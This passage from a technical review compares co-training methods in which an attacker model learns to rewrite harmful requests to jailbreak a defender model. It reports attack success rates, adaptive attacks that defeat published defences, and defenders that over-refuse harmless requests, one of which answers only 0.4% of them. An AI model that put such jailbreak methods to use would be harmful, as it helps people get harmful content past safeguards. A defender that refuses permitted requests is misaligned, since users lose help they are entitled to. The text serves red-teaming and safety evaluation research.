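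The proof also allows the defender's table to depend on whether the original request was harmful. As Paulus and colleagues point out, the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt, so it has to infer whether the request was harmful. Suppose harmful and harmless requests can both arrive in either wording A or wording B. If most A requests are harmful, the defender learns to deflect A and answer B. The attacker then gains by sending harmful requests in B and harmless ones in A, and the defender has to reverse what it learned.

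This is matching pennies, a game in which the players' strategies can rotate. The penalty damps the rotation, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the defender still reacts sharply to changes in the share of harmful requests. If a correct reply earns 1 and the reference deflects A half the time, the best defender deflects A 88% of the time when 60% of A requests are harmful, but only 12% of the time when 40% are.

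Self-RedTeam also proves that at a Nash equilibrium of the plain zero-sum game, every reply by the defender scores at least zero, which Liu and colleagues count as safe. If a reply to some prompt scored below zero, the attacker could exploit that prompt, and the defender would do better to refuse, which they assume scores zero. But the theorem doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium, and the KL penalty changes where training would settle.

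### What each group observed

Self-RedTeam's training curves look like successful co-training. The defender did badly at first and then improved as the attacker's success rate fell. A defender trained only on fixed attacks very quickly became almost perfectly harmless on them, but did worse than the co-trained defender on most of the separate safety tests. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept winning, partly by drifting away from the requests it was supposed to rewrite. By the end, it preserved their intent only about 60% of the time.

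AdvGRPO's rewards fluctuated for about 500 steps before settling, while helpfulness on harmless requests stayed high. Bullwinkel and colleagues evaluated the defender from the point where the attack reward first levelled off, rather than the final one, because further training risked overfitting the defender to a narrow attacker.

The claim of stability for GPT-Red rests on smaller, controlled runs in which a model had to keep following its developer's instructions when other messages told it not to. The attacker's success rate rose and fell as the defender learned to resist each approach and the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues also ran the test for forgetting described above, matching saved attackers against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender. This is better evidence of stability than a smooth reward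 curve, although they did not report variation between seeds. The tasks had answers that a program could check, so the models had less opportunity to exploit a judge's mistakes than in the other three systems.

### Is GRPO unstable?

Paulus and colleagues tried GRPO in AdvGame and saw large swings, lower rewards and a decline in the defender's validation score. Both of their preference losses trained smoothly. The table gives the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B (in percent, lower is better for the defender) for three public collections of hostile prompts: HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN.

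| AdvGame variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| IPO, a similar preference loss | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| DPO, attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| DPO, judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO, current models write the data | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

GRPO did much worse than the full DPO method, but DPO also did much worse when Paulus and colleagues changed only the judge. GRPO requires a score for each reply, so its fairest comparison in the table is with the DPO variant that also uses separate scores. Those two are close on HarmBench, and each does better on one of the other tests. Much of the gap between GRPO and the full method may therefore come from the judge. The run with separate scores had better-looking reward curves than the full method but a less safe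 defender. The heights of the curves aren't comparable because the rewards came from different judges.

The full method generates its training prompts and replies using a moving average of each model's weights. Removing this averaging had the largest effect, raising the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the average smooths out recent changes, much as a slowly moving reference does. Munos and colleagues found no such benefit in their summarisation test, but there both sides had the same task.

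Anyone reproducing AdvGame should check the averaging formula, which is

$$\pi^{\text{avg}}_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\pi^{\text{avg}}_t + \gamma\,\pi_\theta$$

with $\gamma = 0.95$. Taken literally, the average is 95% the current model, so it would hardly differ from training without an average. The text calls 0.95 a decay rate, which normally means that the old average keeps 95% of the weight. The average then lags about 19 steps behind, which fits the large effect much better.

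Bullwinkel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about GRPO. They removed one component of AdvGRPO at a time and trained each variant for 300 steps with three seeds. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the XSTest collection that the defender answers. All values are percentages with standard deviations.

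| AdvGRPO variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 95.6 ± 1.8 |
| Grades combined before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 96.8 ± 2.1 |
| Turns of 1 step instead of 10 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |
| No attacker pre-training | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |

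Without pre-training, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, and its standard deviation tripled. There is good reason to expect this, because an untrained attacker almost always fails, so the defender's rewards are nearly all the same and GRPO has little to learn from. But the 10.3-point difference is only about one standard error, and with three seeds a change in spread this large would occur by chance almost one time in five. The evidence is stronger on HarmBench, where the difference is about two standard errors.

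No variant changed the KL penalty, so the table can't show whether AdvGRPO's stability depends on it. The ablations also tested each component only with the other two in place. The ablation runs ended at 300 steps, well before the point where the main run's rewards settled.

The two projects differ in many other ways:

| | AdvGame with GRPO | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in the Qwen runs | Qwen2.5-32B, one score per reply | GPT-4.1, several grades multiplied together |
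| Attacker at the start | An ordinary chat model | Already trained to attack GPT-4.1 |
| Updates | Both models at every step | Turns of 10 steps |
| Harmless requests | Attacker rewrites them to provoke a refusal | Defender sees them unchanged |
| KL weight | 0.1 for both | 0.1 for the attacker, 0.05 for the defender |
| Listed learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Longest run | 1,000 steps or 48 hours | 500 steps |
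| Sign of stability | Both players' rewards are high and smooth | Defender stays helpful on harmless requests |

A stronger penalty or smaller steps probably don't explain the conflict, because AdvGRPO had a weaker penalty on the defender and a higher learning rate. However, AdvGRPO trains only LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) and keeps the original weights frozen, which may restrict its updates in another way. Pre-training, longer turns and separate normalisation are not individually necessary, since AdvGRPO met its own standard of stability without each.

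That standard is easier to meet than AdvGame's. In AdvGRPO, no attacker targets the harmless requests, so high helpfulness on them doesn't show that the contest between attacker and defender was stable. AdvGRPO's rewards also fluctuated, and Paulus and colleagues might have called some of that instability. Judge quality is the other likely explanation, given how badly DPO did with separate scores. Self-RedTeam also learned from separate verdicts with a similar algorithm, so separate verdicts don't always cause instability.

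Each result may be correct for its own set-up. Paulus and colleagues say that a better search over settings or better rewards might improve GRPO.

### Scores from two different tests

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their AdvGRPO defender with AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, using scores for both baselines copied from AdvGame's paper. The two papers report quite different results for the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame used GPT-4o as the judge and counted only the disguised prompts in HarmBench and WildGuardTest, while AdvGRPO used each test's recommended classifier. Each table cell shows the score before and after co-training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker.

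| Test | AdvGRPO | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 18.8 → 8.1 | 31.6 → 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 85.9 → 31.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 |
| DAN, attack success | 39.3 → 25.7 | 36.3 → 10.3 |
| WildGuardTest, attack success | 23.7 → 2.0 | 38.6 → 1.2 |
| XSTest, requests answered | 95.6 → 95.6 | 82.4 → 81.2 |

AdvGRPO's defender seems much more likely than AdvGame's to answer harmless requests in XSTest (95.6% against 81.2%), but almost all of that gap existed before training. AdvGame reduced successful attacks by a larger proportion on every test, although it also trained on simple requests from WildJailbreak, which may have helped.

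Liu and colleagues' published scores for Self-RedTeam are a better match for AdvGRPO's, because the two papers' starting scores are within a point of each other on WildJailbreak, DAN and XSTest. By these scores, Self-RedTeam's defender is weaker than AdvGRPO's on WildJailbreak, where it scores 48.9%, but slightly stronger on DAN, where it scores 22.2%. In the copied scores, it looked much worse on DAN, at 36.6%.

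### What a KL penalty charges for

Co-training can damage a model in three ways that are easy to confuse. The model can stop writing fluent text, the defender can refuse harmless requests, and the attacker can repeat one kind of attack. A KL penalty discourages text that the reference model would be unlikely to write, so it penalises gibberish heavily but polite refusals and familiar styles of prompt only lightly. The table gives rough penalties at $\beta = 0.1$, for comparison with rewards that typically lie between 0 and 1.

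| Change | Example | Price in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of fluent text | 50 tokens that each had a probability of 0.0001 and now have 0.5 | 43 |
| Refusal of a harmless request | Refusals rise from 5% to 90% | 0.24 |
| Collapse onto one attack | Ten equally likely styles shrink to one | 0.23 |

A model would need an enormous reward to make gibberish worthwhile, but a quarter of a point is enough to make the other two worthwhile. A much larger $\beta$ would discourage those two as well, but it would also limit the changes that make the defender safer.

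Paulus and colleagues include the penalty partly to keep both models' text readable. But none of the ablations above removes the penalty, so its effect on fluency is plausible but untested. A Lagrange multiplier on the share of unreadable prompts, as in an earlier example, would target the same problem directly.

Another term in the objective can also outweigh the KL penalty. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker an entropy bonus to make its prompts more varied. With a maximum weight of 0.1, the attacker's entropy held steady at a moderate level. With 0.15, the bonus dominated training and the prompts became incoherent, despite the KL penalty in the standard loss.

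A model's text can become less useful even if it stays fluent. Self-RedTeam has the attacker and defender each reason privately before writing. With this reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answers, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, despite the KL penalty in the objective. Without the reasoning, the win rate was 37.7%, so the new format probably caused the drop.

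Adding a supervised loss, which trains the model to reproduce the original model's answers, raised the win rate to 38.1% but made the defender less safe. Attack success rose from 27.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 4.0% to 10.6% on DAN. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-Red by mixing ordinary training tasks into the run.

### Refusing harmless requests

A defender that refuses every request is safe but useless. *Chasing Moving Targets* reports that LLM-LAT, an earlier adversarial training method, brought Llama 3.1 close to that point. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

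Refusals are already common in the reference model, so the main protection against over-refusal has to come from the reward. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame let the attacker disguise harmless requests and reward it when the defender refuses them. This did not always prevent over-refusal. With a KL weight of 0.1 on both models, AdvGame's Llama defender went from answering 98.8% of the disguised harmless requests in WildJailbreak to answering 69.9%, although it answered slightly more requests on XSTest. The Qwen defender fell only from 100% to 94.4% on WildJailbreak, so the starting model seems to matter.

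Self-RedTeam without private reasoning had the same problem on Llama, answering only 52.8% of these requests. The full method answered 93.6%, which Liu and colleagues credit to the reasoning. But the full method also adds the supervised loss, which could explain some of the recovery. On the larger Qwen model, where they tested the changes separately, reasoning raised the figure from 94.8% to 95.5%, and the supervised loss raised it to 96.9%.

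AdvGRPO's rubric may encourage flat refusals of harmful requests. The judge grades a reply's match with the request ($a$), its harm ($c$) and its detail ($d$), each from 0 to 10, and the attack reward is

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

A safe reply that gives useful information on a related topic might score $a = 5$, $c = 0$ and $d = 8$. The attacker then earns 0.2 and the defender 0.8, whereas a bare refusal would earn the defender 1. AdvGame instead rewards the defender for offering safe, related information.

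In AdvGRPO, the harmless half of training counteracts this, but only on requests that look harmless. Training against the stronger, 14-billion-parameter attacker produced a safer defender, but it answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, down from 99.2% before training. The defender trained against the smaller attacker answered 95.6%.

### Keeping attacks varied

Like the walker's adversary, an attacker can collapse onto whichever attack wins slightly more often. GRPO can make this worse, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences. Suppose two attack styles start out equally likely and earn 0.85 and 0.80 on average. With the raw rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, the attacker's best policy uses the better style 62% of the time. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, normalising raises the difference from 0.05 to about 0.5,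 and the best policy then uses the better style more than 99% of the time.

The penalty also recovers lost styles poorly, because GRPO estimates the penalty from the attacker's current attempts. If a style's share has fallen to 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no example of it 92% of the time.

The attacker in AdvGRPO collapsed, even though the listed settings give it a KL weight of 0.1. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three ways of handling entropy, training each attacker for 200 steps against a fixed defender. Compared with no entropy control, an entropy bonus made the wording more varied but lowered attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%. A third method, which balances the changes that raise and lower entropy, had almost no effect on either. In all three cases, the attacks relied on a narrow set of ideas. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs a reward for new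 strategies, since different words can express the same strategy.

Training the defender as well can make attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in Self-RedTeam, which also trains the defender. The effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. As the defender learns to resist the most common attack, the attacker has more incentive to use others.

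But co-training with one defender doesn't always stop the attacker from collapsing, as it often did in early experiments for GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues found that adding many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged the attacker to study each one. In their published example, which uses nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one defender often failed against another. This shows that the attacker adapted to its opponent, though it may still have used only one kind of attack against each. The example also has no matching run with a single defender, so it doesn't measure how much variety the extra defenders added.

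None of these experiments varies the KL penalty either. There is better evidence that changing the opponents keeps attacks varied. AdvGRPO's diversity experiment used a fixed defender, so it doesn't contradict Self-RedTeam's result or show how varied AdvGRPO's attacks are when both models learn.

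## Testing whether the constraint is what helped

A stable training run with a constraint does not show that the constraint caused the stability. AdvGRPO's ablation, for instance, did not vary the KL penalty, so the penalty may not have contributed to that system's stability. A convincing test needs a measure of stability chosen in advance, comparison runs that differ only in the constraint, and enough seeds to distinguish an effect from chance.

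### Choosing a measure of stability

"Stable" can mean at least four things, and a constraint can improve one of them while making another worse.

| Measure | How to compute it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between seeds | Standard deviation of the final return over independent runs | Runs that all fail in the same way have a small spread |
| Gap between best and last checkpoint | Return of the best saved policy minus that of the last one | The best of many noisy scores is partly luck |
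| Size of the swings | Standard deviation of one run's return over its last 20 or so checkpoints | A short window misses slow swings, and steady improvement looks like a swing |
| Loss to a new opponent | Fall in return when a new adversary trains against the frozen policy | A weak new adversary makes any policy look robust |

Noise in the evaluation inflates the second and third measures. Suppose each checkpoint's score is the average return over 25 episodes, and the episode returns have a standard deviation of 50. The checkpoint scores then have a standard deviation of 10 even if the policy has stopped changing, and the best of 20 will typically be about 19 points above their average. Every arm of the experiment therefore needs the same number of checkpoints and test episodes.

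Smoothing can hide swings in a run's return. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports smoothed final returns, but also gives the standard deviation of each run's return over its last 20 checkpoints. The median of these standard deviations over 50 seeds was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for two versions of a deep Q-network, a standard learning algorithm, and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. Scoring each run by its last checkpoint alone, instead of smoothing, made the deep Q-networks' results vary more between seeds.

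Scores from the best checkpoint are not comparable with scores from the last. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) rescored the Atari-playing algorithm DER with the more generous procedure used for the published results of a rival, CURL. The published figures had put CURL ahead, but DER scored far above it under the same procedure.

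### The comparison runs

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Constraint off, everything else unchanged | Training would have been stable anyway |
| Constant penalty, set to the average of the adjustable one | A penalty helps, but adjusting it does not |
| Lower learning rate without the constraint | Anything that slows the policy would help |
| Equal tuning budget for each arm | The constrained method had more attempts at finding good settings |
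| Same number of samples | The constrained method learned from more experience |

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared PPO without a constraint, PPO with a constant penalty (the cost subtracted from the reward) and two kinds of Lagrange multiplier on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. Unconstrained PPO kept the average cost below the limit in 12% of cases, the constant penalty in 50%, a PID multiplier in 79% and a plain multiplier in 96%. The unconstrained runs show that a few of these successes needed no constraint. The comparison with the constant penalty is less conclusive, because a better-chosen constant might have done better. When Spoor and colleagues searched for the best constant, the gap between the penalty and a learned multiplier was much smaller.

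For the learning-rate control, researchers can measure the average divergence per update in the constrained run, then lower the unconstrained run's learning rate until its updates are about the same size. If the swings shrink just as much, the constraint helped only by making updates smaller.

A fair comparison also needs the methods to share the same training setup. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives all its safety methods the same underlying algorithm (TRPO), network and training procedure. But identical settings may still suit one method better than another. On a task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip range from 0.3 to 0.1. This change alone raised the rewards of three constrained methods from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had outperformed them.

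The method tuned over more settings gains an advantage even when no setting is really better. The best of 24 equally good settings will score about 1.9 standard errors above their average, and the best of 6 about 1.3. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes this bias. Sample counts should include the adversary's experience and any pre-training.

### Successes that are not

A constraint can make training steady by preventing learning, just as a learning rate of zero would. Plotting the return and the divergence from the starting policy will show whether this has happened. The constrained policy can also be compared with an earlier checkpoint of the unconstrained run that has the same divergence from the start. If that checkpoint performs equally well, stopping early would have achieved as much as the constraint.

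The constraint may also have weakened the adversary, particularly if it applies to both players. Scoring both agents against both adversaries would test for this and takes no further training. Suppose the constrained walker scores 210 against its own adversary and the unconstrained walker scores 160 against its own. If the unconstrained walker also scores 210 against the constrained run's adversary, the difference came from a weaker opponent.

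An average cost below the limit can hide many violations. Suppose the limit is 25, and out of 100 episodes 80 have a cost of 5 and 20 have a cost of 90. The average is 22, so the policy meets the limit, but one episode in five has a cost more than three times the limit. Tomilin and colleagues would call this policy safe, because they compare the limit with an average over 128 episodes. Sootla and colleagues instead want the limit to hold in every episode, with probability one. No finite test can establish that. Even after 128 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A paper should therefore report the share of violating episodes and the highest costs as well as the average.

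### When the KL estimate is wrong

A low measured divergence can be an error in the measurement. A language model has too many possible replies to sum over, so training code averages a formula over replies that the model has written. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses three such formulas, usually called k1, k2 and k3. If $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a reply $y$ sampled from the current policy $\pi$, they are

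$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

k1 and k3 are correct on average, while k2 is biased. The table shows their estimates for the walker that bends its knee half the time under the reference policy. Each entry gives the average and standard deviation of the estimate from a single sample.

| New probability of bending | True divergence | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
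| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 ± 0.199 | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.368 ± 0.659 | 0.285 ± 0.337 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

For the small change, the average of k1 over 100 samples is negative about 18% of the time, although a true divergence is never negative. k3 is much less noisy than k1 for the small change, but not for the larger one. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers another unbiased estimator whose variance is never higher than k1's. *KDRL* (2025) notes that comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary rather than only on the sampled tokens also reduces the variance.

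If the formula is part of the loss, its gradient matters more than its value. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) explains that k1's gradient averages to zero, so it doesn't restrain the policy, while k2's gradient is correct on average. AdvGRPO uses k3 in its loss, and k3's gradient is that of the divergence with its arguments reversed. Suppose the walker now bends its knee 99.9% of the time. When it doesn't, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is about 6 with k2 and about 500 with k3. This may help explain the 2025 paper's ablation, in which k3 produced severe gradient spikes and k2 trained steadily. The choice of estimator can therefore cause instability that looks like a fault of the penalty.

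The samples must also come from the policy being scored. According to PyTorch's documentation, k3 is unbiased only on such samples. After several updates on one batch, the tokens come from an older policy, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that none of the configurations it discusses is unbiased in that case. It is therefore better to measure a finished policy's drift on new text generated from it.

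### Training a new adversary

Testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks shows only whether it resists those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some of these defences relied on training against attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only training that optimises the attacks inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness. This is a reason to expect more from co-training, but a co-trained defender still needs to be tested against attacks adapted to it.

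A newly trained adversary can approximate the policy's exploitability, as Timbers and colleagues proposed. For a fair comparison between arms:

1. Freeze the last checkpoint of every run, since that is the policy whose stability is in question.
2. Train at least three new adversaries from different seeds against each policy, with the same attack budget and number of steps in every arm. Continue training the run's own adversary as well.
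3. Continue until the damage levels off. If it is still growing, the test is too short.
4. Choose the most harmful adversary, then measure the agent's return against it on new episodes, so that a lucky score doesn't decide the result.

Training new adversaries against an agent gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. If they take 60 points from the unconstrained agent and 40 from the constrained one, the constrained agent may be more robust, or it may only be harder for this learning algorithm to attack. Trying other kinds of attack helps to distinguish these explanations. On a subset of their tests, Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one human attacker succeeded in every case. They also warn that automated judges can be unreliable, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

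### What a few seeds can show

The sample size is the number of independent training runs. Testing five policies from five runs on 1,000 episodes each measures those policies precisely, but gives little evidence of how a policy from a sixth run would perform.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates the number of seeds that a claim requires. Its figures match the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

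$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \text{ seeds per arm}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the true difference. If success rates vary by 5 percentage points between seeds, a gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per arm and a gain of 2 points needs about 99.

Only very large effects are likely to show up with five seeds. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports simulations of Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads. With five seeds, the test detected a difference of one standard deviation 27% of the time and a difference of two standard deviations 77% of the time. A non-significant result from five seeds is therefore weak evidence that a constraint makes no difference. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018),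 a difference that was not significant with five seeds had a p-value of 0.0037 with ten. Researchers should fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until a result becomes significant produces false positives.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, and the number of runs it needs depends on how many tasks are pooled. Colas and colleagues say never to use it with fewer than 50 seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that it gave good intervals from about ten runs, but they pooled 26 games, so ten runs supplied 260 scores. For one robot task with five seeds, Welch's test is the safer choice. For many tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all the scores and so limits the influence of a few extreme ones. They also prefer reporting intervals to labelling results significant or not significant.

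Close agreement between a few seeds can be luck. Tomilin and colleagues found that, on two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20. Even if all five runs are stable, a standard 95% interval for the chance that the next run is stable extends down to 57%.

Claims about the spread between seeds are especially hard to support. With five seeds per arm and normally distributed scores, one standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With ten seeds, a factor of 2 is enough. It is often easier to measure the size of the swings within each run and compare the averages between arms.

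### An invented ablation

In this invented example, a team claims that a reference penalty stabilises a walker's adversarial training. They train five seeds in each of three arms, with equal tuning and the same number of samples. Before starting, they choose the size of the swings as their main measure and the return against a new adversary as their second. The walker's return with no adversary rises from 40 to about 250 in every arm, so no arm is stable merely because it failed to learn.

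| Arm | Swings in each run | Average | Return against a new adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 48, 31, 62, 39, 55 | 47 | 176, 204, 131, 181, 158 | 170 |
| Lower learning rate | 22, 33, 26, 17, 27 | 25 | 193, 169, 180, 215, 188 | 189 |
| Reference penalty | 16, 24, 13, 30, 17 | 20 | 201, 183, 214, 165, 192 | 191 |

For the swings, the standard deviations between seeds are 12.3 without a constraint and 6.9 with the penalty. The standard error of the difference in averages is

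$$\sqrt{\frac{12.3^2}{5} + \frac{6.9^2}{5}} \approx 6.3$$

The difference of 27 is 4.3 times its standard error. Welch's test gives a 95% interval of 12 to 42 and a p-value of about 0.005. The team planned two comparisons on this measure, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level of 0.05 by two, and the p-value is below the resulting threshold of 0.025.

The second comparison, with the lower learning rate, gives a difference of 5 and an interval from −4 to 14. The penalty might be better than the lower learning rate, or slightly worse. If the true difference is 5, the team would need about 26 seeds per arm to have a good chance of detecting it.

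On the second measure, the penalty's advantage over no constraint is 21 points, with an interval from −14 to 56. Returns also vary less between seeds with the penalty (a standard deviation of 18.5 instead of 27.3), but the ratio of 1.5 is far below the 3.1 needed to show a difference with five seeds.

The team can conclude that the penalty reduced the swings compared with unconstrained training, but not that it did more than a lower learning rate would have, or that it made the walker more robust. Without the learning-rate arm, the reduction in swings would have looked like much stronger support for their claim.

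### A checklist for readers

- **Measure.** Which kind of stability improved, and did the researchers choose that measure before seeing the results?
- **Checkpoint.** Do the scores come from the last checkpoint in every arm?
- **Constraint off.** Is there a run that differs only in the constraint?
- **Simpler remedies.** Did a constant penalty or a lower learning rate work equally well?
- **Fair effort.** Did every arm have the same tuning budget and number of samples, and did the final runs use new seeds?
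- **Learning.** How far did the policy move, and how well does it perform with no adversary?
- **Opponent.** Did new adversaries train against the frozen policy until the damage levelled off?
- **Cost.** What share of episodes exceeded the limit, and by how much?
- **KL estimate.** Which estimator did the researchers use, was it part of the loss, and which policy produced the samples?
- **Seeds.** How many independent runs are there, and does the interval for the difference exclude zero?
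- **Judge.** For language models, did a person or a second judge check the successful attacks?
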